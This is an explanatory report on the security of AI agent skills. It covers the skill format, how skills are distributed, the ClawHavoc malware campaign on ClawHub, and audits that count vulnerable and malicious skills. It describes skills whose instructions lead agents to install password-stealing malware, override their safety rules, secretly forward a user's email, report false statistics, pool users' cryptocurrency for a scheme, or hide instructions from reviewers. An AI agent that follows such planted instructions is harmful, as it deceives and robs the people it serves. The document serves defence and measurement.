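# Can AI agents trust skills downloaded from public repositories without security screening?

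## What an agent skill is and what it can do once installed

An agent skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts and other files, that an AI agent loads for a particular kind of task. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks with tools such as a command line, files and the web. People write skills for filling in PDF forms, reviewing code, marketing and research. Anyone can publish a skill, and an agent usually runs it with the same permissions as the person using the agent. Attackers have already spread malware through public skill marketplaces.

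Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced the format on 16 October 2025 in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and released it as an open standard on 18 December. The programmer Willison (2025) noted on 19 December that OpenAI was missing from the list of adopters, then added the next day that OpenAI had put skills into the documentation of Codex, its coding agent. By October 2026 more than 70 agent platforms had adopted the format, including ChatGPT, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, according to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026). That foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, now maintains the standard. Security guidance for people who write and install skills was still an item on the proposed roadmap at the handover.

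### A small skill, from folder to result

A skill needs only one file, SKILL.md, according to the official Agent Skills documentation site. The file starts with a name and a description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. A skill can also include scripts, templates and reference documents.

The tutorial in Agent Skills' *Quickstart* builds a complete skill, named roll-dice, in under 20 lines. The description covers what the skill does (roll dice with a random number generator) and when to use it (for any request for a die roll). The body contains a short command that produces a random number, with a note that the agent should fill in the number of sides.

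An agent loads a skill in stages. When a session starts, it reads only the name and description of every installed skill, which takes roughly 50 to 100 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), according to the Agent Skills guide for developers. If the user then asks for a roll of a 20-sided die, the agent compares the request with the descriptions, picks roll-dice and loads the full SKILL.md. It then puts 20 into the command, runs it and reports the number. The standard's term for this is progressive disclosure, and it lets an agent keep dozens of skills available without reading them all in full.

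In most agents, the model chooses a skill by judging its description, which the skill's author wrote, rather than by following a keyword list or other fixed rule. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that an author can therefore word the description so that agents pick the skill for the tasks the author wants to target. Nothing in the format verifies that the skill's instructions match its description.

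Roll-dice has no separate script. If its author had moved the command into one, the agent would have run the script at the last stage, normally without reading it. Anthropic counts this as an advantage. Its own PDF skill includes a program that lists the fields in a form, and Claude can run it without loading either the program or the PDF, which saves space and makes the result repeatable. The drawback, in the words of Li and colleagues, is that the agent "sees a result without seeing what produced it." An agent with access to the folder could open the script first, but the format does not require it to.

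### Why a skill is not just another software package

Programmers have installed strangers' code for decades. A package from npm, the main public library of JavaScript code, can run anything on the machine and gets little vetting before publication. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) rate skills the same on both counts, but they say an agent acts on a skill with a great deal of autonomy, whereas an npm package has none.

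A package does only what its code does, but a skill also contains plain-language instructions. These have no effect until an agent reads them, and can then lead it to use any of its tools. The agent might open a file, send a message or run a command even though no code in the folder does so. Someone who inspects only the scripts will miss these actions. Reading the instructions as well helps, but the same sentence can lead to different actions depending on what the user has asked for, and Li and colleagues accept that no inspection can find every behaviour a skill might cause.

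Prompt injection is text that makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. One defence is to separate instructions from data, as a well-built database query separates the command from what a visitor types into a form. Li and colleagues argue that this defence doesn't work for skills, because a skill itself consists of instructions. They also hold that the format gives an active skill the authority of the agent's operator, so the agent follows it without confirming each step. This second claim is probably too strong as a general statement, because the Agent Skills developers' guide allows agent makers to list skills either in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) or in a tool's description, and Li and colleagues note that models differ in how they resolve conflicts between a skill and a user.

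A skill's instructions and scripts normally have the same access as the user. On a personal computer, this can include documents, source code, saved passwords and keys, and any account the user has logged into. How much of this a skill can reach depends on the product. Li and colleagues observe that the same SKILL.md runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access, through Anthropic's programming interface, but with the user's full local privileges in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code has since gained isolation modes, which users must switch on. A skill's author can also list the tools the skill needs in an optional field, but the standard does not require agents to enforce that list. Claude Code takes the field into account, but Anthropic's kit for building other agents does not read it.

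A person who approves a skill for installation sees its description and perhaps the text of SKILL.md. According to Li and colleagues, that single approval then covers everything the agent can do, in every later session. The literature calls this mismatch the consent gap. Some agents do ask again before they run a command, and the dice tutorial tells readers to expect this. Liu and colleagues doubt that such prompts protect people for long, because users tire of them. The developers' guide advises agent makers to exempt skill folders from file-access prompts, since constant dialogs would interrupt the work. A skill's effects can also outlast its use. Many agents read standing instructions from files at startup, and a skill with permission to write files could change those instructions.

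ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI offered from 2023, were an older and stricter design. They ran on the provider's servers, declared their possible operations in advance and had to pass a review before publication. Few developers adopted them, partly because writing one required programming expertise, and OpenAI shut them down in April 2024. Anyone who can write clear instructions a page long can write a skill, which explains much of the format's growth and security risk.

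### How skills arrive, and who looks at them first

Most of the evidence concerns marketplaces, which are public sites that list skills for installation. Some host the files, and others link to repositories, which are public stores of files with their version history, usually on GitHub. *Malicious Or Not* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes three marketplaces as they stood on 9 March 2026.

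| Marketplace | Where the files are | Who or what checks them | Skills listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub, for the OpenClaw agent | On ClawHub itself | The operator reviews uploads; the malware service VirusTotal and a detector based on a language model scan them | 18,412 |
| skills.sh, for any agent | In outside repositories | Scanners from several outside firms | 86,800 |
| SkillsDirectory, for Claude | In outside repositories | The operator moderates submissions; more than 50 automated rules | 36,109 |

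The marketplaces added automatic scans after reports that they were distributing malicious skills, and they show users the verdict beside each skill. Li and colleagues, writing later in 2026, still found no mandatory security review at the major marketplaces. Both accounts can be true if the verdict only informs users and doesn't block skills, but the description of ClawHub as a reviewed collection is harder to reconcile with Li and colleagues' finding.

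A marketplace that hosts its skill files can at least take a skill down, but one that only links to a repository can't control what the repository's owner does later. When Holzbauer and colleagues tried to collect the skills that marketplaces listed, 21,800 were no longer in the repositories.

The numbers have grown sharply since March. In October 2026 Anthropic reported 1 million published skills and nearly 280 million installations. Jones, in *Agent Skills*, a post for the Agentic AI Foundation, attributes the million to skills.sh alone, so it doesn't count every skill. Even one marketplace is hard to measure. The table lists 86,800 skills, while Holzbauer and colleagues indexed 157,191 entries in their crawl of skills.sh. They then searched GitHub and found 91,583 skills that were missing from their marketplace downloads, more than a third of the distinct skills they gathered.

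A user who downloads a skill directly from GitHub instead of through a marketplace is responsible for any checks. Users can also load skills unintentionally, because many agents look for them in the project folder they are working in. Someone who downloads an unfamiliar project just to examine it may therefore load its skills too. The Agent Skills guide suggests that agents load these skills only after the user has marked the folder as trusted, but agent makers don't have to follow this suggestion.

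A link on a web page can also lead to a skill, with no reviewer in between. *Agent Skills discovery*, from specification.website, describes a draft convention, led by the internet company Cloudflare, under which a website lists its skills at a fixed address where any agent can find them. The list includes a hash for each skill, a short fingerprint that changes if the file's contents change. An agent can use the hash to confirm that it received the file the site meant to send, but not that the file is harmless, because the same site supplies both the skill and the hash.

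Agents may also find skills on their own during a task. Holzbauer and colleagues mention Moltbook, a discussion site for bots, as a place where an agent could read about a skill and get it. If the agent is free to install what it finds, it can do so without the user even glancing at the skill's description.

The newest way to supply Claude with skills entered public beta on 24 November 2026. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced that servers that already supply Claude with tools, through a connection standard called the Model Context Protocol, can now supply skills too. Shopify, HubSpot and Atlassian were among the first companies to do so. The feature is on by default for individual paying subscribers. Users install nothing, and the skills update with the server, so trusting such a skill means trusting the server's operator both now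 and after every update.

### Bad intentions, bad workmanship and two kinds of protection

A malicious skill is one that somebody built or altered to harm the person who installs it. A vulnerable skill has a security weakness that its author may not have intended, such as broader access to files than the task needs. An honest author's skill can become malicious if an attacker takes over the account or repository behind it. Tools that count dangerous skills often cannot tell malicious skills from vulnerable ones. Liu and colleagues say their detection method cannot reliably distinguish deliberate password theft, careless code and patterns that merely could enable harm, so they call all three "vulnerabilities". A high percentage in such an audit therefore does not show how many authors intended harm.

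Screening means any security check of a skill before an agent may use it. Either people or a scanner, which is software that inspects a skill and gives a verdict, can do it. At launch, Anthropic left screening largely to users. It advised them to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit any others thoroughly, starting with the bundled files. Few people can audit a folder of scripts well.

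Pre-selection goes further by limiting an agent to skills that someone has already reviewed and approved. At the marketing agency Brainlabs, Jones reports, employees submit skills for human review before the skills go out to the company's agents. An agent restricted in this way cannot use an unreviewed skill, even a harmless one. The reviewers can still make mistakes, but they have far fewer skills to check. The payments company Block, for instance, has an internal marketplace of hundreds of skills, compared with the million on skills.sh.

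### Was it safe, and is it still the same skill?

Whether an agent can trust a skill depends on whether the skill was safe when somebody checked it and, separately, whether the version that runs is the one they checked.

The first part depends on how many malicious skills a scanner passes (its misses) and how many harmless ones it flags (its false alarms). The second part would remain open even with a perfect scanner. Li and colleagues explain that approval applies to a skill's identity rather than to a particular version of its contents, so anyone who later changes the skill inherits the approval. The Agent Skills guide permits agents to reread a skill's instructions at each use, which saves memory but can also make it easier for these later changes to reach the agent.

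A skill can become harmful even if its folder never changes, because its scripts often rely on outside packages that the computer downloads when a script runs. SafeDep's *Agent Skills Threat Model* warns that an attacker who controls such a package could make it harmful after a reviewer has found nothing wrong with the skill. The standard's own documentation is consistent with this warning. Agent Skills' *Using scripts in skills* advises authors to name an exact version of each outside package so that a command behaves the same over time. SafeDep makes a tool for vetting packages and skills, and much of the other evidence on skill security also comes from firms that sell security products, so their counts should be treated with some caution, though this warning does not depend on a count.

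The general remedy is pinning, which ties an installation to one exact version identified by a hash. The files a pin covers cannot change unnoticed, but anything the skill downloads while it runs needs its own pin. Pinning also doesn't help if a skill was malicious from the start, and removing that skill from a marketplace does not remove the copies already on users' machines.

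## ClawHavoc: malware in a marketplace without screening

In late January 2026, attackers began uploading malicious skills to ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, and were soon adding them by the hundred. Most were designed to get people to install software that steals passwords and cryptocurrency. The security company Koi disclosed the main campaign on 1 February and named it ClawHavoc.

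### A popular agent and an open marketplace

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025. The agent runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through messaging apps such as Telegram and Signal. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* attributes part of its appeal to the chat interface and its ability to start tasks on its own. By 15 February 2026, the project had 196,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity (Willison, 2026).

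Steinberger renamed the agent from Clawdbot to Moltbot on 27 January, at Anthropic's request, and then to OpenClaw a few days later. Impostors took over the abandoned account names within hours, and users had a harder time telling which sites and tools were official.

ClawHub let anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old publish a skill, The Hacker News reported after Koi's disclosure. OpenClaw's *ClawHub* (2026), the marketplace's documentation, gives the same rule in a copy dated 2 February, so the rule probably already applied in January. OpenClaw described the waiting period as a way to slow abuse without blocking honest contributors. It could do little to stop an attacker willing to wait a week, and nothing to stop one who had taken over an older account. Bitdefender's *Technical Advisory* (2026) reports signs of such a takeover: one account dating from 2016 published both clean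 and malicious skills.

Users had few ways to judge a skill, and download counts could be faked. In January Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, published a harmless test skill on ClawHub and used a flaw in the site to push its download count above 4,000. The skill rose to the top of the charts, and real developers in seven countries then downloaded it, according to The Stack. It only displayed a message saying the user had been hacked. Steinberger responded to wider criticism of his project's security by calling the project an unfinished hobby that most non-technical people should not install.

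Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc* (2026), a report from the emergency response team of a Chinese antivirus company, dates the first known malicious skill to 27 January. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) counts 28 malicious skills by 29 January and another 386 between 31 January and 2 February. A single account, hightower6eu, published 354 of the 386. Another account uploaded a new malicious skill every few minutes in early February, which suggested to Bitdefender that a script was uploading them. *SoK* (2026), an academic survey of agent skills, places the episode within weeks of ClawHub's launch.

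Koi's discovery began with an OpenClaw agent that researcher Oren Yomtov had set up to help with his work. According to the company's post, which is written in the agent's voice, the agent asked who was vetting the skills it kept installing. Koi (2026) then audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, with Yomtov checking every finding. The audit found 341 malicious skills, and 335 of them used nearly identical methods and appeared to belong to one campaign.

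OpenSourceMalware published its own findings at about the same time. Its researchers found their first malicious skill within minutes of starting to look, and many of the malicious skills had the harmful instruction in plain text in the first paragraph of SKILL.md. They saw no evidence that any security tool was scanning the listings. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* mentions some limited automated analysis, but any such analysis missed skills that a person could have caught by reading a few lines.

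### Malware presented as required software

A typical ClawHavoc skill posed as a cryptocurrency wallet tracker or a tool for summarising YouTube videos. It came with long, professional-looking documentation, which Antiy CERT suspects the attackers generated with AI. The documentation presented the malware as an additional program that users had to install from an outside site before the skill would work.

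VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) examined one skill, a supposed finance tool, that contained almost no code. No antivirus engine flagged the skill file, but 16 flagged the Mac program that its instructions told users to install. A check therefore has to cover what a skill asks people to install as well as the files in its folder. For users, the simplest protection is to refuse any skill that requires an unfamiliar program from another source.

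Accounts differ on who carried out the instructions. Koi and Antiy CERT describe a person following what looks like an ordinary setup guide. Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes instructions that the agent follows. Both could happen, because the agent reads the same text as its user and can often run commands. But where a person had to act, installing the skill was not enough to infect the computer. Antiy CERT adds that technical expertise was poor protection, because people who work with AI tools are used to installing extra components and may not question one more.

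Six of the 341 skills fell outside the main campaign. Three of them also relied on users installing a fake required program, but the other three worked even if the user installed nothing extra. Two of these were tools for Polymarket, a site for betting on future events. They appeared to work as described, but hidden code gave an attacker control of the computer during normal use. The third was a weather skill that sent its author the agent's settings file, which could contain keys to paid AI services.

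Koi, VirusTotal and Antiy CERT identified the main Mac malware as Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. OpenSourceMalware thought its sample was probably a new strain of a different program, NovaStealer. Atomic Stealer collects saved passwords, browser data, Telegram chats, documents, the keys programmers use to log in to servers, and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The Windows malware could record what a person typed.

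Cryptocurrency users were the main target. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* (2026) classifies 54% of the malicious skills it found as cryptocurrency tools, 24% as social media tools, 17% as updaters and other maintenance tools, and 5% as productivity tools. The productivity tools all imitated Google Workspace. Koi also found 29 skills whose names imitated that of ClawHub's own command-line tool, to catch users who mistyped it. Bitdefender detected hundreds of OpenClaw installations in corporate environments, so some of the potential victims were using it at work.

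### Why the counts differ

The published totals range from 341 to 1,184 within a week. Most of the difference comes from when each firm looked and whether it included skills that ClawHub had already removed.

| Source | Date in 2026 | What the firm counted | Malicious skills | Skills examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | Every skill on ClawHub | 341 (12%) | 2,857 |
| Bitdefender | First week of February | Skills it analysed | Around 17% | Not given |
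| Antiy CERT | 5 February | Packages in ClawHub's history, including removed ones | 1,184 | Not given |
| Koi | 16 February | Skills found as the marketplace grew | 824 (under 8%) | Over 10,700 |

Koi's first count is the easiest to interpret because it covers every skill available at the time and has a clear total. But it was taken during the mass upload, so it was out of date almost at once. For example, VirusTotal had analysed 314 skills from the account hightower6eu by 2 February and found them all malicious. Three days later, Antiy CERT attributed 677 skills to the same account.

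Most of the 1,184 malicious packages in Antiy CERT's larger total were no longer on ClawHub when the company published its report. The marketplace had 3,498 skills at that point, after a large-scale removal, so dividing 1,184 by 3,498 would not give the share of skills that were malicious. Antiy CERT's total also most likely exceeds Koi's later one because it includes removed packages.

Bitdefender's figure of around 17% is harder to check because it was given without a total. Its advisory for businesses reports almost 900 malicious skills, "nearly 20%" of all packages, and elsewhere puts the number of outside skills at 5,000, which gives about 18%, so the estimates are compatible. They are higher than Koi's 12%, probably because Bitdefender's scans included more of the mass upload.

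By 16 February Koi's count of malicious skills had more than doubled, but the marketplace had almost quadrupled in size, so the malicious share fell below 8%. Koi's count appears to include skills that ClawHub had since removed. If so, the malicious share of skills that people could still install was even lower.

A few publishers supplied nearly all of the malicious packages. Antiy CERT traced its 1,184 packages to 12 accounts, two of which supplied 1,067, or 90%. Many packages were copies under slightly different names, including 28 versions of one supposed updater. The percentages therefore show how much of the catalogue the attackers had filled, but they are a poor guide to the number of attackers or a particular user's chance of picking a malicious skill.

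These counts are a worse guide to other marketplaces. ClawHub served a single agent that had suddenly become fashionable and was popular for cryptocurrency trading, and the counts come from the weeks when scripts were flooding the marketplace. Estimating what share of skills on skills.sh or GitHub is malicious requires separate surveys of those collections.

### Downloads and victims

Recorded downloads were in the thousands, though the counts may not be reliable. Snyk found one malicious skill with 7,743 downloads, and OpenSourceMalware put the total for hightower6eu at almost 7,000. The 60 malicious packages that Antiy CERT found still available on 5 February had 14,285 downloads in total.

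These download counts do not show how many victims there were. O'Reilly's test had shown that anyone could inflate a download count, and Li and colleagues report that the ClawHavoc attackers did so to rank their skills above legitimate ones. Some of the real downloads must have come from researchers, and many other people may have downloaded a skill without installing the program it called for.

None of Koi, OpenSourceMalware, Antiy CERT or Bitdefender reports how many victims were confirmed or how much money was stolen. An AI-generated timeline at the end of Antiy CERT's report states that the malware had infected Windows and Mac users by 30 January, but it gives no figure or source. *SoK* cites more than 135,000 OpenClaw installations, in 82 countries, that were exposed on the internet. This figure counts insecure deployments of the agent and does not show how many people had installed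 a malicious skill.

The number of victims is unknown, and the lack of a count is weak evidence that few people were harmed. Atomic Stealer works in the background, and Bitdefender points out that people often notice only after their money is gone. Even then, they might have no reason to suspect a skill.

### Removals and later campaigns

Koi gave ClawHub its full list of malicious skills. OpenSourceMalware had written to Steinberger and the site's administrators several times, and reported in early February that the vast majority of the skills it had found were still in OpenClaw's public repository. On 3 February, an advisory on GitHub said the skills had been removed by hand, but Antiy CERT found 60 packages still there two days later.

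Removing a malicious skill from ClawHub did not always get rid of it. ClawHub took down the skill with 7,743 downloads on 3 February, but Snyk found a renamed version later that day, which had nearly 100 installations by the time Snyk published its warning. When OpenClaw's team deleted a skill from the marketplace, its files also stayed in the project's GitHub repository, according to OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight* (2026). People who copied that repository received the malicious skills too.

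Steinberger added a way for signed-in users to report skills. ClawHub automatically hides a skill once a fourth user reports it, and each user can have up to 20 active reports. Reporting can work for an occasional bad skill, but not against mass uploads. Hiding hightower6eu's 354 skills at once would have taken at least 71 people. Later in February, ClawHub introduced automated scanning with VirusTotal, which OpenClaw said would not catch everything, and O'Reilly joined the project as lead security adviser.

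Unit 42 examined ClawHub between February and May and found five malicious skills that the scans in place had not blocked. Malicious skills could therefore still get through, but how often is unclear because Unit 42 doesn't report how many skills it examined or how many the scanners stopped. Unit 42 is also not an independent check on Koi, because it is part of Palo Alto Networks, which now lists Koi's product among its own.

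Two of the five, published on 17 May, were close copies of the ClawHavoc skills. They posed as assistants for TradingView, a site for market charts, and again presented malware as required software, but the malware and its server were new. ClawHub's automated audit had passed one and given no verdict on the other. A third skill delivered Atomic Stealer and exploited a limit on what scanners inspect. People could still download this skill in mid-May, although the security company JFrog had disclosed it in March. This delay is harder to excuse than failing to catch the skill at first, because the marketplace only had to act on a public warning.

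The remaining two skills made money without installing malware. One offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges, but its instructions required the agent to always use links that earned the publisher a commission. It fetched the list of products from the publisher's website each time, so the publisher could change the recommendations after installation even if the skill's files were pinned.

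The other skill directed agents to pool their users' cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet for the launch of a new token. The operator would buy first, at the lowest price, and could sell later to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for genuine demand. Unit 42 does not say how much money either scheme made. After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts that published them.

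## Audits of public skills: how many are dangerous

The ClawHub counts come from one marketplace during an attack. Two much larger surveys found a far smaller share of malicious skills, about 1 in 600 and 1 in 300. Security weaknesses are much more common. An audit from January 2026 found that 26.1% of skills had at least one.

### Weaknesses in a quarter of skills

The 26.1% figure comes from Liu and colleagues, who collected 42,447 skills in December 2025 from two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. They removed duplicates, very short files, non-English skills, and skills whose repositories had disappeared, which left 31,132.

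The SkillScan tool searched each skill's instructions and scripts for risky patterns, such as code that reads passwords or sends data to an outside address. Separate detectors looked for manipulative language and exposed secrets. These searches flagged 12,847 skills. A language model then read each flagged skill in full and classified 8,126 of them as vulnerable.

A skill needed to match only one of 14 patterns to count. The most common group of patterns, found in 13.3% of skills, could let private data leave the computer. Skills that sought or used more access than their purpose seemed to require made up 11.8%, and 7.4% relied on outside code unsafely, for example by not naming an exact version of a package. Some skills belong to several groups. Only 0.7% contained prompt injection, but Liu and colleagues suspect that their tool missed some, because harmful instructions in ordinary language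 are hard to detect.

Many of these weaknesses are minor. About half of the flagged skills, 12.8% of the total, had only low-severity problems, which usually come from careless habits such as copying an old template. Another 8.1% of the total had problems that could be careless or deliberate. The remaining 5.2% had a high-severity pattern, which Liu and colleagues describe as likely malicious. That description seems too strong, because when they examined the 87 riskiest skills by hand, they found clear signs of malicious intent in only 23.

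Skills with scripts were about 1.7 times as likely to be vulnerable as skills that contained only instructions (40.6% compared with 24.2%). Liu and colleagues report an odds ratio of 2.12, which is higher because odds are the chance that a skill is vulnerable divided by the chance that it isn't. Part of the difference between the two groups may come from the method, since a script gives the tool more code to match against its patterns.

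Avoiding skills with scripts would not solve the problem. Only 11.5% of the skills had scripts, so about four in five vulnerable skills contained none. Skills updated in the past 90 days were vulnerable about as often as the others.

### How accurate the scanner was

Two security researchers labelled 200 skills by hand, without seeing the results of the tool SkillScan, and judged 63 of them vulnerable. SkillScan flagged 52 of those 63, plus 8 that the researchers had not judged vulnerable.

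Precision is the share of flagged skills that have the problem, here 52 out of 60, or 86.7%. Recall is the share of skills with the problem that the tool finds, here 52 out of 63, or 82.5%. Low precision wastes reviewers' time on false alarms, and low recall leaves dangerous skills in circulation. Raising one often lowers the other. Pattern matching alone had a recall of 91.2% but a precision of only 71.4%, and adding the language model removed many false alarms but also made the tool miss more skills with the problem.

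SkillScan flagged 26.1% of skills as vulnerable, and its misses and false alarms almost cancel out in that figure. In a hand-labelled sample, it found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills and wrongly flagged 8 of the other 137, or 5.8%. If the true vulnerable share is *v*, the tool should flag 0.825*v* + 0.058(1 − *v*) of all skills, and setting that equal to 26.1% gives a *v* of about 26.5%. Liu and colleagues put the plausible range at 23% to 30%, because the sample was small and the language model sometimes classified the same skill differently when they ran it again.

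Half of the eight false alarms were legitimate security tools. A program for testing a company's defences has to look for passwords and sensitive files, so its behaviour resembles an attack. SkillScan flagged 67.4% of the security skills in a separate sample, but the researchers reviewed 60 of the flagged skills and concluded that about two-thirds were behaving as security tools should.

A precision of 86.7% would not carry over to a search for malicious skills, because precision depends on how common the problem is. Suppose 100 skills in a collection of 60,000 are malicious, and a scanner has the same error rates as SkillScan. It would find about 83 of them but also flag around 3,500 harmless skills, so its precision would be just over 2%. Anyone who wants to count malicious skills therefore has to check the flagged ones in another way. Holzbauer and colleagues later found that many scanner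 flags are indeed false alarms.

### Testing what suspicious skills do

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) carried out that kind of check in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. Several of the researchers had also worked on the January audit. They collected 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces in January 2026.

They counted a skill as malicious only if it did something harmful, such as stealing passwords, sending out private data or manipulating the agent, and its design pointed to deliberate abuse rather than a bug, so a dangerous skill that was just carelessly written would not count.

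Pattern searches and a language model first narrowed the collection to 4,287 suspect skills. The researchers ran each one several times in a sandbox containing fake passwords and keys, and recorded which files it touched and where it sent data. In these tests, 762 skills did something suspicious. Two researchers then reviewed each of these and confirmed 157 as malicious. Most of the rest were harmless security tools, such as password managers.

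The 157 confirmed skills are 0.16% of the collection, or about 1 in 630. The marketplaces removed 147 of them within 30 days of the researchers' report, and eventually all 157. The removals give some outside support to the classification, although a marketplace has little reason to keep a skill that researchers have called malware.

The true number is higher. The researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that their first search had not flagged, and they stopped each test after 60 seconds. They also reread a sample of 413 unconfirmed suspects and found that 1.9% were attacks the test had missed. If that rate holds for all the unconfirmed suspects, it would add about 80 malicious skills and bring the share of skills that are malicious to roughly 0.24%.

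In 93.2% of the 413 skills in the same sample, the researchers found code or instructions that take effect only under conditions the test had not met. These cases are harder to interpret because plenty of ordinary software behaves this way, and Liu, Chen and colleagues list them separately from the missed attacks. If all of them were malicious, the share of malicious skills would be about 4%. It is probably much closer to 0.16%, since most of the suspected skills that did act suspiciously turned out to be harmless.

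### Data thieves and agent hijackers

The attackers behind the 157 skills mostly used one of two strategies. The researchers classified 110 of the skills as data thieves, which run code from outside the skill and typically collect passwords or keys and send them to the attacker. Another 16 were agent hijackers, which use written instructions to override the agent's safety rules or its user's wishes. One of these, an email skill, made the agent secretly copy messages to an outsider. Only eight skills combined the two.

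A screening program that watches for suspicious code and network connections can catch a data thief but may miss an agent hijacker. The researchers found 84.2% of the harmful elements in SKILL.md files, including many from data thieves.

One publisher uploaded 85 of the 157 skills. Each imitated a different brand, but all 85 contained the same 26 lines assuring users that their passwords were safe. No skill looked unusual on its own, but a marketplace could easily have found the whole group by comparing new submissions with one another. As on ClawHub, there were fewer attackers than malicious skills.

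### Counts from security companies

The security company Snyk audited 3,984 skills at the height of ClawHavoc, using data up to 3 February 2026, and confirmed 76 as malicious, or 1.9% (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*). The paper's summary gives 3,984 as the total from ClawHub and skills.sh together, but the paper later gives the same number for every skill ever hosted on ClawHub. The later description is more plausible, because Snyk scanned only the 100 most used skills on skills.sh. Nearly all of the sample came from ClawHub in either case.

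Snyk's count of 76 malicious skills is clearly too low, as its researchers acknowledge. Koi had already found 341 malicious skills on ClawHub by 1 February. Snyk's team worked from a copy of the marketplace's data and counted only skills that a person had confirmed were malicious.

Their scanner found at least one critical problem, meaning prompt injection, malicious code or a download from a suspicious source, in 534 skills (13.4%). This definition of danger is much narrower than the one behind the 26.1%, since it leaves out careless handling of passwords and packages without a fixed version. The scanner's flags are not confirmed attacks, but ClawHub had so many malicious skills that week that a large share of the 534 may well have been really malicious.

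All 76 confirmed malicious skills set off the detectors for malicious code and suspicious downloads. The reviewers only looked at skills the scanner had already flagged, so this result doesn't show that the scanner catches every malicious skill.

None of the 100 most used skills on skills.sh had a critical problem. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues attribute this to curation and popularity, and warn that they did not scan the rest of the marketplace. The result therefore can't show that skills.sh as a whole is safer than ClawHub.

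The antivirus company ESET (2026) analysed the largest collection, nearly 900,000 skills, in the first half of the year. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the number of skills ESET blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000 during that period, and the number it considered suspicious rose from about 10,000 to over 25,000. The later figures are about 0.3% and 2.8% of the skills analysed.

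The fivefold rise may reflect rapid growth in the total number of public skills. Without the total at the start of the period, nobody can work out whether the malicious share went up. According to Palmer, the suspicious group includes thousands of tools that are not outright malicious but that criminals could easily adapt.

### Why submitted skills are not a random sample

VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) reports the highest share of malicious skills for a large collection. By October, the company had analysed 35,878 skills and classified 6,637 (18.5%) as malicious.

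VirusTotal analyses the skills that people and programs send to it, not a random sample of public skills, and people who distrust a skill have more reason to send it. ClawHub, the marketplace that attackers flooded, also scans its uploads with VirusTotal, so its skills may be heavily represented. VirusTotal (2026) explained in June that its add-ons for AI agents upload compiled programs automatically, upload archives only if the user allows it, and never upload scripts or text files. A skill made up entirely of text would therefore arrive that way only by deliberate choice.

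These influences don't all push the figure in the same direction. For instance, ClawHub's scans bring in harmless skills as well as malicious ones. No simple correction would turn 18.5% into an estimate for all public skills. Some of the 6,637 were demonstrations with harmless effects, which VirusTotal counted because people had submitted them as installable skills.

The collection is more useful for studying what malicious skills look like. VirusTotal found no malicious code in 62% of them because the harmful part was an instruction in plain language. One skill, supposedly for looking up World Health Organization statistics, made agents report a false malaria figure for Nigeria, an error the user might never notice.

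Snyk's results seem to conflict with this, since all 76 of its confirmed skills triggered the malicious-code detector. But the two samples are eight months apart, and Snyk's comes from a period when attackers mainly used skills to spread conventional malware. The results probably differ because the samples contain different kinds of attack and the companies define malicious code differently.

Reading a skill before installing it can help a good deal, because in most of the malicious skills that VirusTotal examined, the harmful instruction or code was visible to anyone who opened the files, though it might look routine. It was hidden from human readers in only 90 of them, or 1.4%, a figure VirusTotal considers a minimum. Screening software can deal with such concealment if it converts a skill to plain, fully visible text before checking it.

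### Why both figures can be true

The two studies with Liu as first author both used skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, about a month apart, so most of the difference between their results comes from what they counted. In 10,000 skills from those sites, the results imply about 2,600 with a weakness and 16 that the researchers could confirm as malicious.

Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, measured danger and intent separately in the same 6,309 listings from skillsmp.com and ClawHub. Seven in ten showed signs of at least one powerful ability, such as running commands or changing files. The researchers judged that about a quarter created serious exposure, meaning a mistake or an attack could do a lot of damage. Only about 1 in 20 had a threat score high enough to suggest malicious intent.

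That last figure is likely to change because the researchers had not finished checking the flagged skills by hand, and they did not report what share of them were real threats. They did read 140 randomly chosen skills that had passed and found no missed threats. This gave them 95% confidence that the scanner had missed threats in no more than about 2.1% of the skills it passed, which could still mean more than 100 missed threats among roughly 6,000 skills. The audit also left out the most popular and least used skills, so its percentages do not describe either marketplace as a whole.

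A user can't see most of this exposure when choosing a skill. Pandey and colleagues could read the settings of 6,061 listings, and only 770 included a list of tools the skill would use. In 59% of those 770, the list left out something the skill could do.

| Audit, 2026 | Skills examined | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, January | 31,132 from two marketplaces | Skills with at least one of 14 risky patterns, according to software | 8,126 (26.1%) |
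| Liu, Chen and colleagues, February | 98,380 from the same two marketplaces | Skills confirmed as malicious after a test run and human review | 157 (0.16%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, data to 3 February | 3,984, nearly all from ClawHub | Skills with a critical problem, according to software | 534 (13.4%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, data to 3 February | The same 3,984 | Skills confirmed as malicious by a person | 76 (1.9%) |
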